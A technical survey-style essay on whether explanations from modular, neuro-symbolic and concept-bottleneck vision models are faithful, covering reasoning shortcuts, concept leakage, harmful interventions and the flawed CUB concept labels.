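Subramanian and colleagues call the property they measured *module-wise faithfulness*. Their score is a more direct test of grounding than of faithfulness, because it compares each module's output with what a person would expect from the module's name. It doesn't test whether the next module uses that output.

Suppose `find[dogs]` chose exactly the right boxes, but a flexible `count` module worked out the number from the visual features and barely used the probabilities. `find` would get a perfect F1 score, although the program would misdescribe how the network counted. This can't happen with a `count` module that only adds the probabilities, because it has no other information. The way the modules connect therefore provides evidence about faithfulness that the F1 score leaves out. Testing faithfulness directly would require changing a module's output and checking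 whether the answer changed accordingly.

### Programs written by language models

More recent systems use a language model to write a program and ready-made models to carry out its steps. *Visual Programming* (2022) introduced an early example, VisProg, and other systems soon wrote their programs in ordinary Python. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes such code as a "glass-box" view of the model's problem-solving, in which every line is an explicit, verifiable step.

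*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) gives an example of a program that answers whether a picture contains a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program calls a vision model to locate both objects, crops the image around each, uses a second vision model to judge whether each is plastic, and combines the two answers with an "or". The cropping and the "or" are exact, but the second vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for the laptop, which was plastic, so the final answer was wrong. A reader can see from the program which step failed, but the reason is hidden inside the vision model.

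As language models have improved, fewer of the errors seem to come from the programs. VisProg's developers inspected about 100 GQA examples and found that incorrect programs were the leading source of error, affecting 16% of the examples. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, attributed 58% of errors to program logic. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* checked 100 examples from each of three datasets and found very few incorrect programs; most errors came from the vision models. These checks covered different systems and tasks, so the trend is only approximate. If it's real, the remaining errors are concentrated in the vision models, whose internal steps people can't read.

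An incorrect program can still give the right answer, so checking only the wrong answers misses some faulty programs. If the question is "Is there a red car next to the bus?", a program that only looks for a red car will often be right. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, report that about a third of the programs behind correct answers were wrong. In a sample of 100 such programs by a small language model, 23 needed significant rewriting. In their method, a language model describes test images and the answers a correct program should give. An image generator draws the images, and the system keeps the program that passes the most tests. This reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%.

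Some newer systems also leave the last step to an opaque model. *pySpatial* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) answers questions such as "What is behind me?" from a few photographs of a room. A language model writes a program that reconstructs the room in three dimensions, turns a virtual camera by 180° and draws the new view. The turn is exact geometry, but the reconstruction comes from a neural network that estimates the depth of every pixel. A model that handles both text and images then answers the question using the new view and the original photographs.

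This system scored 58.6% on a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4.1-mini without the tools, so the program helps overall. But the last model can still produce any particular answer without using the new view. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (Wust, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the reasoning in explicit symbolic form, but it relies on a vision-language model for perception and so still depends on that perception being accurate.

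### Checking the evidence behind correct answers

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that combine code and images, warns that a valid program can still use irrelevant evidence in plausible steps. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in models that crop a large photograph to look for a small object. They asked GPT-4o whether at least one crop clearly showed something the question mentioned. This was true for only 57% of the correct answers from a model called DeepEyes and 43% of those from another, Pixel-Reasoner. For the rest, the crops were not the evidence for the answer.

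Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for useful crops as well as for correct answers. This resembles giving modules their own targets, except that another model judges the crops. CodeV matched DeepEyes's accuracy of 84.8%, but it produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop for 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. Some improvement on this measure was to be expected, because the judge in training applied a standard similar to GPT-4o's. On a harder test with larger images, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly, but it produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop for only 13.3%.

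A relevant crop may still make no difference to the answer. When Hou and colleagues masked the crops, removed them, or replaced them with noise or another part of the picture, CodeV's written reasoning changed in about 80–90% of cases, but its final answer changed in fewer than 10%. For the other two models, the answer changed in fewer than 6%. All three models have only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. They also still had the original photograph, and the model that Hou and colleagues built CodeV from had answered 75% of the same questions correctly without cropping.

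## Correct answers from wrongly assigned concepts

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network called the concept extractor estimates which concepts are present in an input such as a photograph. Logical rules that people wrote in advance then derive the answer from those concepts. Training adjusts only the extractor, so no later step can learn to make up for its mistakes the way the flexible `count` module made up for `find`'s.

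### From an image to an action

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise goes. The extractor takes an image from the car's camera and gives each of the two concepts a probability. The rule, K, then determines the probability of each action y for the image x:

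P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every combination of concepts c for which K gives y.

Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92.

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so the training data usually contain only images and correct actions. Training adjusts the extractor to make the correct action more probable. But swapping the two numbers, giving "red light" 0.2 and "pedestrian" 0.9, leaves the probability of stopping at 0.92, so training on actions alone doesn't favour either version.

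The formula above describes DeepProbLog, the best-known design. The experiments below also use two others, logic tensor networks and the semantic loss. Logic tensor networks use graded truth values, as IBM's logical neurons do. The semantic loss penalizes the network during training for concepts and answers that conflict with K. After training, the network answers without applying K, so its answers can still break the rules. Marconato and colleagues argue that the basic mix-ups are the same in all three designs, because all three give the same answer whenever the extractor assigns the concepts with certainty.

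### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of concepts that still yields correct answers under the given rules. We can count the shortcuts in the driving example by listing the four possible situations and asking what the extractor could report in each. These are three of the possibilities:

| Actual situation | Intended report | Concepts swapped | Always "red light" |
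|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Both | both | both | red light |

The car goes only if the extractor reports neither concept, so the extractor must report "neither" when the road is clear. In each of the other three situations, any of the three reports that make the car stop gives the correct answer. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give only correct answers, and only one of them is intended.

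In general, M situations that share an answer multiply the number of mappings by M^M. If we add a green light and let the car go only when the light is green and there is no pedestrian or red light, seven of the eight combinations of concepts mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings always give the correct answer. This count excludes extractors that treat images of the same situation differently or spread their probability over several reports.

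A car that has swapped the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" stops for a pedestrian and gives "red light" as its reason. This explanation is faithful in one sense, because the rule did act on the value called "red light". But the network had assigned that value to a pedestrian, and a passenger who could see the road would know this was wrong.

Designers can remove many shortcuts by making the extractor process each concept separately. Suppose each concept may depend on only one feature, either pedestrians or red lights. If both depended on pedestrians, the car would drive through red lights, so each concept must depend on a different feature, and the extractor must report it exactly when that feature is present. That reduces the 27 mappings to two, the intended one and the swap. The swap also becomes impossible if each part of the extractor receives a piece of the image that can contain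 only its own kind of object. In a similar case from Marconato and colleagues, the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ. Separate processing cuts the mappings from 16 to two, the intended one and a shortcut that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

The difficulty is separating the objects. Two digits side by side are easy to separate, but a street scene needs a box around each object. Datasets seldom include these boxes, and a program that draws them makes its own errors.

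### When the rules change

As long as the car follows the original rule, none of the 26 shortcuts affects its driving. But suppose we put the same extractor in an ambulance whose rule lets it go through a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If the extractor has swapped red lights and pedestrians, then when someone steps into the road, it outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on.

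Of the 27 mappings, 15 would make the ambulance drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian in the road. Another eight would only make it stop needlessly at red lights. The other four always give the right action under both rules, assuming the ambulance knows when there is an emergency.

A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians wouldn't help, because the proof would be about the concept named "pedestrian" and not about people in the road.

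### What determines which shortcuts exist

On every input that the training data and rules cover, a shortcut gives exactly the same answers as the intended mapping. A test set of the same kind therefore can't reveal it, however large the set is. Marconato and colleagues show that when several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, even unlimited, error-free training data may not settle what the concepts mean. They count the shortcuts as

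(number of mappings α that the network can learn for which K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training data) − 1,

where g is the true combination of concepts, α(g) is what the extractor reports, and the 1 is the intended mapping. The formula shows three things that a designer can change, and the training error is a fourth:

- **The rules.** If K calculates 2a + b from two yes-or-no concepts, each of the four combinations has its own answer and there are no shortcuts. If K is "a or b", there are 26.
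- **The training data.** Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and trains on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 ways to read the four digits. One is to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the 5, then the 4 and 3, and finally the 2, which leaves only the intended reading.
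- **The range of networks.** Separate processing rules out mappings in which one object affects the report about another.
- **The training error.** An extra penalty can make some mappings worse than the intended one even though their answers are just as good.

In favourable cases, accurate answers guarantee accurate concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem from 2023 about networks that process k objects separately and in the same way. The rules must give a different answer when every object is of one kind than when every object is of another. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are different, but "do these digits differ?" doesn't, because the answer is "no" for both pairs. When the condition holds, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error, as the answer error approaches zero. With two digits, lowering this bound by a factor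 of 10 requires an answer error 100 times smaller, so the guarantee can be weak in practice.

### Checking the rules in advance

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines whether the rules alone are enough to exclude shortcuts. It treats the problem as a puzzle in which a solver must assign a concept to each of the network's outputs without breaking a rule. It mostly considers one-to-one assignments, in which no two outputs get the same concept. If the intended assignment is the only solution, there are no shortcuts of this kind.

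They prove that this requires a property they call discrimination, which means that swapping two concepts in a valid assignment never produces another valid one. The property is necessary because a successful swap would be a second solution. The driving rule lacks it because "pedestrian" and "red light" can change places.

But rules can pass the test and still allow shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three outputs and the concepts 0, 1 and 2. The rules are that the second output is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 coming after 2. The intended assignment is 0, 1, 2, and swapping any two of these numbers breaks a rule. However, 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy both rules, because replacing every number with the next one preserves the order. The test misses these assignments because it only checks swaps.

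The algorithm therefore searches for shortcuts, which are valid assignments other than the intended one. If it finds one, a repair step picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong and adds a rule that sets that output's meaning. Each repair removes at least one shortcut and often more. Suppose the concepts are the digits 0 to 3, the first and last of four outputs must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy these constraints. Setting the first output to 0 leaves two, and setting the second to 1 leaves only the intended one.

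Checking whether a set of rules allows shortcuts is useful before training, but Takemura and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable in the worst case, as is counting the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool called countrss that estimates the number instead.

The theorem about swaps covers only one-to-one assignments. In the driving example, only six of the 27 mappings keep all the situations distinct, so a similar restriction would leave out the other 21. The algorithm can also search for assignments that aren't one-to-one. The method also assumes that the network treats all images of a concept alike. If it classifies some 4s as 4 and others as 9, fixing the meaning of one output doesn't guarantee that the concepts are assigned correctly.

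### Measured concepts

The rsbench suite is a set of tasks on which reasoning shortcuts are possible. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used three of them:

- MNIST-EvenOdd asks for the sum of two handwritten digits but includes only some of the possible pairs.
- Kand-Logic asks about patterns in pictures of geometric figures. The concepts are three shapes and three colours.
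- BDD-OIA asks what a car should do, given an image from its camera. The concepts are 21 possible reasons, such as a red light.

The table shows each network's F1 score for identifying the concepts, averaged over the concepts. "Standard" networks trained without concept labels. Those in the other two columns also had a few labelled images.

| Task and design | Standard | Pre-trained on labelled images | Prototypes |
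|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, logic tensor network | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, semantic loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic, logic tensor network | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The three standard network designs identified only 8–13% of the digits correctly, when random guessing would get about 10%. On Kand-Logic, they got 35–39% of the shapes and colours right, compared with about 33% for guessing.

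On MNIST-EvenOdd, the standard networks used only two or three of the ten digits on average, which can be enough to get the sums right. For example, if the only pairs are 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, a network can classify both digits of the first pair as 3 and both digits of the second as 5.

A low concept score is evidence of a shortcut only if the answers are accurate. Marconato and colleagues say that predictors can reach high accuracy on BDD-OIA while confusing pedestrians with red lights. On Kand-Logic, though, Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that prototypes significantly improved the answers as well as the concepts. The standard networks must therefore have gotten a fair number of answers wrong, and some of their concept errors were probably ordinary failures to learn. How common shortcuts are outside benchmarks is also hard to determine, because concept labels are usually unavailable there.

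Without concept labels, researchers can train several networks and compare the concepts they assign to the same images. If all the networks answer accurately but assign different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Labels, rules and extra tasks

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, since the training error then increases when the extractor classifies a pedestrian as a red light. The main problem is the number of labels needed. In the worst case, people must label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Large pre-trained models could supply labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

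Sometimes a designer can add a rule instead. If K also includes the rule that a light can't be red and green at once, an extractor that reports a pedestrian at a green light as a red light will violate it. This works only if the added rule is true and the training data include pedestrians at green lights. Addition has no equivalent, because any further restriction would change the task.

Another option is to train one extractor on several tasks. Training the car on both the ordinary and the emergency rule would cut the 27 mappings to four. Those four differ only in whether they output a red light when there is a pedestrian, which doesn't affect the action under either rule.

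The choice of tasks matters. For the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the number of possible readings falls as follows:

| What the network must answer | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

A network trained on both the sum and the product could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, because the swap leaves the sum at 9 and the product at 20. It could swap 2 and 3 in the same way. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that the two tasks together leave only the intended reading. Someone also has to collect the correct answers for every additional task, and there's no general method for finding tasks that will remove all the shortcuts.

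### Reconstruction and its combinations

A reconstruction penalty needs no concept labels. A second network rebuilds the input from the extracted concepts, and the training error rises if the reconstruction is poor. If the extractor outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, the second network cannot reconstruct both correctly from that output. In the driving example, the penalty would exclude the 21 mappings that merge situations, but not the swap, which keeps all the information. The method also adds a network to train, and a list of concepts contains far too little information to rebuild a street scene.

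In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests on MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone was almost useless, with a concept F1 of at most 0.07. They also tried labelling every image of a 4 or a 9, and adding an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all the concepts about equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
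| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Andolfi and Giunchiglia say that only the three older remedies combined came close to their prototypes. In their own results, however, entropy and labels did just as well without reconstruction in two of the three designs. That combination still needed labels for every image of two digits, while the prototypes needed one labelled image of each digit.

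### Prototypes

In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, the network turns each image into a point in a space where it can measure distances. The *prototype* of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled images. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

P(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d²),

where d_c is the distance to the prototype of c and the sum covers all the competing concepts. If the only competitors are 4 and 9, and the squared distances are 1 and 3, the probability of a 4 is about 0.88.

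If only one 4 is labelled, its point is the prototype, so the network can't easily call that image anything else. Other images with similar points also count as 4s. The rules still adjust the network during training, but the labelled images now keep the concepts in place. In theory, if every image of a concept is closest to the same prototype, one labelled image per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image would.

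The benefit of prototypes is clearest on the digits. There, DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of 0.96 with prototypes, compared with 0.55 with an ordinary extractor pre-trained on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies. On Kand-Logic, pre-training reached 0.91 and prototypes 0.94, so most of the improvement there came from simply having a few labels.

Having a labelled example of every concept helps. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one concept in Kand-Logic without a labelled example, DeepProbLog's score with prototypes fell from 0.94 to 0.65. When they left two concepts without one, it fell to 0.42.

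The results on BDD-OIA are much weaker, even with 126 labelled images, each with 21 yes-or-no labels. Prototypes raised the concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16, but the reported margins were 0.13 and 0.15, so the improvement is uncertain. A score of 0.16 would also be far too low for anyone to rely on the car's stated reasons. The network also used a wider range of concepts, which is a more convincing gain. Street scenes probably don't form the neat clusters that the theory assumes. Researchers have also tried concept labels, entropy penalties and other remedies on BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues list none that prevents all its shortcuts.

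### Networks that report their uncertainty

If designers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least try to make the network uncertain about the concepts involved. Ideally, the network would be confident that the car must stop and that there is a pedestrian or a red light, but uncertain which.

A network that treats the concepts as independent can't give stopping a probability of 1 unless it gives at least one concept a probability of 1. If it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, the probability of stopping is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training therefore pushes it towards confidence in at least one concept, even when the data don't justify any.

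BEARS avoids this problem by training several extractors, usually five to ten, to answer correctly while disagreeing about the concepts. One might report pedestrians as red lights and another might do the opposite. Averaging their reports gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which they agree. A later method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts in stages, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on BEARS, though some of them helped develop these methods.

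Neither method teaches the network what the concepts should mean, but people can use the uncertainty to decide which explanations to distrust and which concepts to label first. In tests, choosing what to label based on BEARS's uncertainty corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than using an ordinary predictor's uncertainty.

### When the network also learns the rules

All these remedies assume that K is correct and fixed. If the network also learns the rules, it can get both the concepts and the rules wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

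Suppose a network must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. Its training data include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The network could represent each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, and learn to subtract the second number from the first. That gives the right answer for all the training pairs but −1 for the missing combination.

Joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and many of the remedies work less well against them. Even accurate concept labels don't guarantee that the network will learn the right rules. In this example, the network correctly identifies which digits are odd but applies the wrong rule to them.

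## Concept layers that carry more than their concepts

The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to train on images whose concepts people have labelled, as a *concept bottleneck model* does. One part of the network predicts a score for each concept, and a small final layer predicts the answer from those scores alone. The final layer learns from data instead of following a fixed rule, so it can use any information in the scores, even information unrelated to the named concepts.

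### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues write the network as f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into a list of concept scores and f is the final layer. One of their networks grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. Another identifies birds from 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as "black wings". The bird photographs come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 species.

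They compare three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent* training teaches g to predict the concepts from images and f to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training.
- *Sequential* training teaches g first and then trains f on g's scores, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- *Joint* training adjusts both at once to reduce the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. The smaller λ is, the freer the network is to change the concept scores in whatever way helps the answer.

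| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Typical error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The concept layer reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues explain that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the answer. That should worry anyone who wants to read the concepts, because a modified concept may no longer be the one that people labelled.

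The design's main attraction is that people can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and the final layer recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. A concept can be useful without causing the answer, because a correction changes only a score in the network. Swelling doesn't cause arthritis, for example, but correcting its score can still improve the grade.

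### Wings at 0.95 and wings at 0.65

Suppose a network has to tell robins from penguins, and one of its concepts is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the true label is always 1 and doesn't distinguish them. But the network scores every robin 0.95 and every penguin 0.65. If we count any score above 0.5 as "yes", its concept accuracy is 100%. A final layer that computes σ(20ĉ − 16), where ĉ is the score, then gives "robin" a probability of 0.95 for the robins and 0.05 for the penguins. The network's explanation for a robin would be "robin, because it has wings", though that reason applies equally to penguins.

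This is *leakage*, information in a concept's numerical value beyond whether the concept is present. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the answer, as in this example, from leakage about other concepts. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write their measure of leakage about the answer as

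max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true label and y is the class. H(y) is our uncertainty about the class before we know anything else, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for two equally likely classes. I is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

The label "has wings" is the same for both birds, so I(c; y) = 0. The score identifies the bird with certainty, so I(ĉ; y) = 1. The leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. If 10% of the robins scored 0.65 and 10% of the penguins scored 0.95, knowing the score would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bird, and the leakage would be 0.53.

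Leakage can cause an accurate correction to produce a wrong answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual way to change a concept to "yes", which is to set its unit to the 95th percentile of its values across images. In our example, that is the robins' score. If someone sees a wings score of 0.65 for a penguin that plainly has wings and corrects it to "yes", the network will answer "robin".

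Parisini and colleagues give a more serious example, a network that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the network learns to encode clues about spread in its score for tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade will also overwrite those clues.

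They also show leakage developing in a small experiment where the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept. They list the main causes of leakage as weak training on the concept labels, missing concepts, a final layer of the wrong form, and concept values that can hold too much information. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would make our robins and penguins identical. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained networks with rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition.

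Their measures were better than earlier ones at predicting how networks respond to corrections. But the formula can't show whether the final layer uses the extra information. It also misses some bad concepts. If the label "red breast" separates robins from penguins, I(c; y) equals H(y) and the leakage is 0, even if the network gets its "red breast" score from the lawn behind the robins.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

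Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from how these networks train. The concept error depends only on how well a unit's value predicts its concept, so it doesn't penalize extra information in that value. If the extra information helps the network predict the answer, it lowers the total error, so training tends to keep it. They point out that in the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

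Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, penalises any variation in a unit that its concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target. Before squashing, scores of 0.95 and 0.65 correspond to values of about 2.94 and 0.62. The penalty would therefore leave our robins' value almost unchanged and raise the penguins' to about the same level. The network also adds random noise to each value, which blurs any small differences that remain.

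To test this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the list of concepts and measured how much the concept layer still revealed about them. The table gives the share of uncertainty about the withheld attributes that the layer removed, beyond what the concepts explain. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures that vary in only a few ways, such as shape and orientation, while the other three datasets contain photographs.

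| Dataset | Leaked, standard | Leaked, strongest penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The MPI3D result strongly supports their argument. The standard network almost always named an object's shape correctly, even though its concepts were only weakly related to shape. Without leakage, its accuracy fell to about 24%, the accuracy of two other designs that remove most of the extra information before predicting the answer from the concepts. The standard network's success therefore came almost entirely from information outside its named concepts.

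The remedy is much less effective on photographs. It left almost all the measured leakage in CIFAR-10, and the change on CUB is within the reported margins of error. The measure may also be too narrow for CUB, because an ordinary network with no concept training also scored 3.8%. The penalty did little damage to the concepts, since concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on any of the three photograph datasets.

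Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty also generally gained the most from corrections, except on AwA2, where all the designs performed about equally. With standard networks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from the list, for example, a network that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. On this view, designers should let the network use the missing information, as long as people can still correct the concepts.

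Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the rest of the concept layer holds all the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the concepts. *Localisation* means that the information about each concept is in the part of the layer that a correction changes. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values.

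The main test uses CUB with only 22 concepts. It compares a leaky network, which has 500 extra unlabeled units that the final layer can use freely, with an independently trained network that has only the 22 concepts.

| | Leaky network | Independent network |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |

ROC-AUC is the AUC that Carrow and colleagues used, averaged here across concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each final layer uses for each species, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same in both networks. Two independent networks that started from different random weights shared 4.45, while a leaky network trained without the extra penalty shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Since the leaky network also responded well to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we should call it less interpretable.

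These measures barely distinguish the two networks, which is to be expected. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If birds with wings score 0.95 or 0.65 and everything else scores 0.1, the ROC-AUC for "has wings" is 100%, even though the leakage between robins and penguins is at its maximum. When the extra information has its own 500 units, the 22 concept scores can stay free of it while those units determine the answer.

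Comparing the weights has a similar weakness. Five weights of 2 add up to 10, but 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50, so the five largest may contribute only a small part of the total. A weight's importance also depends on how much its unit's value varies.

The leaky network correctly identifies about 26 more birds in every hundred than the independent one, and most of that advantage must come from its unnamed units. For those birds, a list of the 22 concepts omits information the network needed to reach its answer.

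Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no network can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. But the independent network calculates its answer only from 22 named scores, so those scores and the network's weights completely explain its prediction, even when it is wrong, though they can't explain the bird's true species. The leaky network identifies birds more accurately, but its explanations are less faithful.

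The paper also calls most complaints about interpretability unfalsifiable, because the critics don't define the term. Forward simulation, in which people predict each network's answer from its concept scores and largest weights, would provide a testable definition. People would probably do worse on the leaky network, because 26 points of its accuracy come from something other than the concepts.

The practical argument is stronger. Few people would use a network that misidentifies half the birds, and a partial explanation can still be useful if readers know it is partial. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a separate unit for useful information outside the concepts, so that the named units carry only their own concepts. An explanation could then include how much of the answer came from the separate unit.

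### Corrections that do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky networks stop responding to corrections, which the extra penalty is supposed to prevent. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, shows that the penalty doesn't reliably prevent this.

They prove that even if a network meets the localisation condition exactly and the sufficiency condition as closely as we like, correcting its concepts can raise its average error by any amount. For example, suppose the right output is 1 when a concept is present, and the network adds the concept score to the value of an unlabelled unit. On dark photographs, the concept score is wrongly 0, and the unlabelled unit has learned to output 1 to compensate. Correcting the score to 1 then makes the total 2, which is wrong.

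The proof shows only that such networks can exist, so Verghese and colleagues also trained networks on CUB, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the average error at any point was higher than with no corrections.

With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the error on average, but 91.2% of the correction orders were harmful at some point before that. This matters because most people will stop after checking a handful of concepts.

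Verghese and colleagues therefore added another penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the error:

max(0, error after the correction − error before it).

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase along the way from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because it includes even tiny increases in average error. But an average over many photographs can hide large changes in individual cases, and a clinician is usually correcting one case. The simulation corrected concepts at random, while an expert would probably start with those that look wrong or matter most. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species, which is also when leakage is most useful.

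### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Most of these results involve CUB, whose concept labels have a serious flaw. Koh and colleagues reduced label noise by taking a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows are labelled "black wings", every photograph of a crow gets that label, even if the wings are hidden. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these species-wide labels agree with the original labels for each photograph only about 82% of the time.

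A network that detected only visible features should therefore match the species-wide labels about 82% of the time, but Koh and colleagues' networks matched them about 97% of the time. Networks can do this by identifying the species and then predicting its typical features, whether or not they are visible. Some of the disagreement is human error, since only one person labelled each photograph, but the gap was nearly as large for labels that the annotators were certain about.

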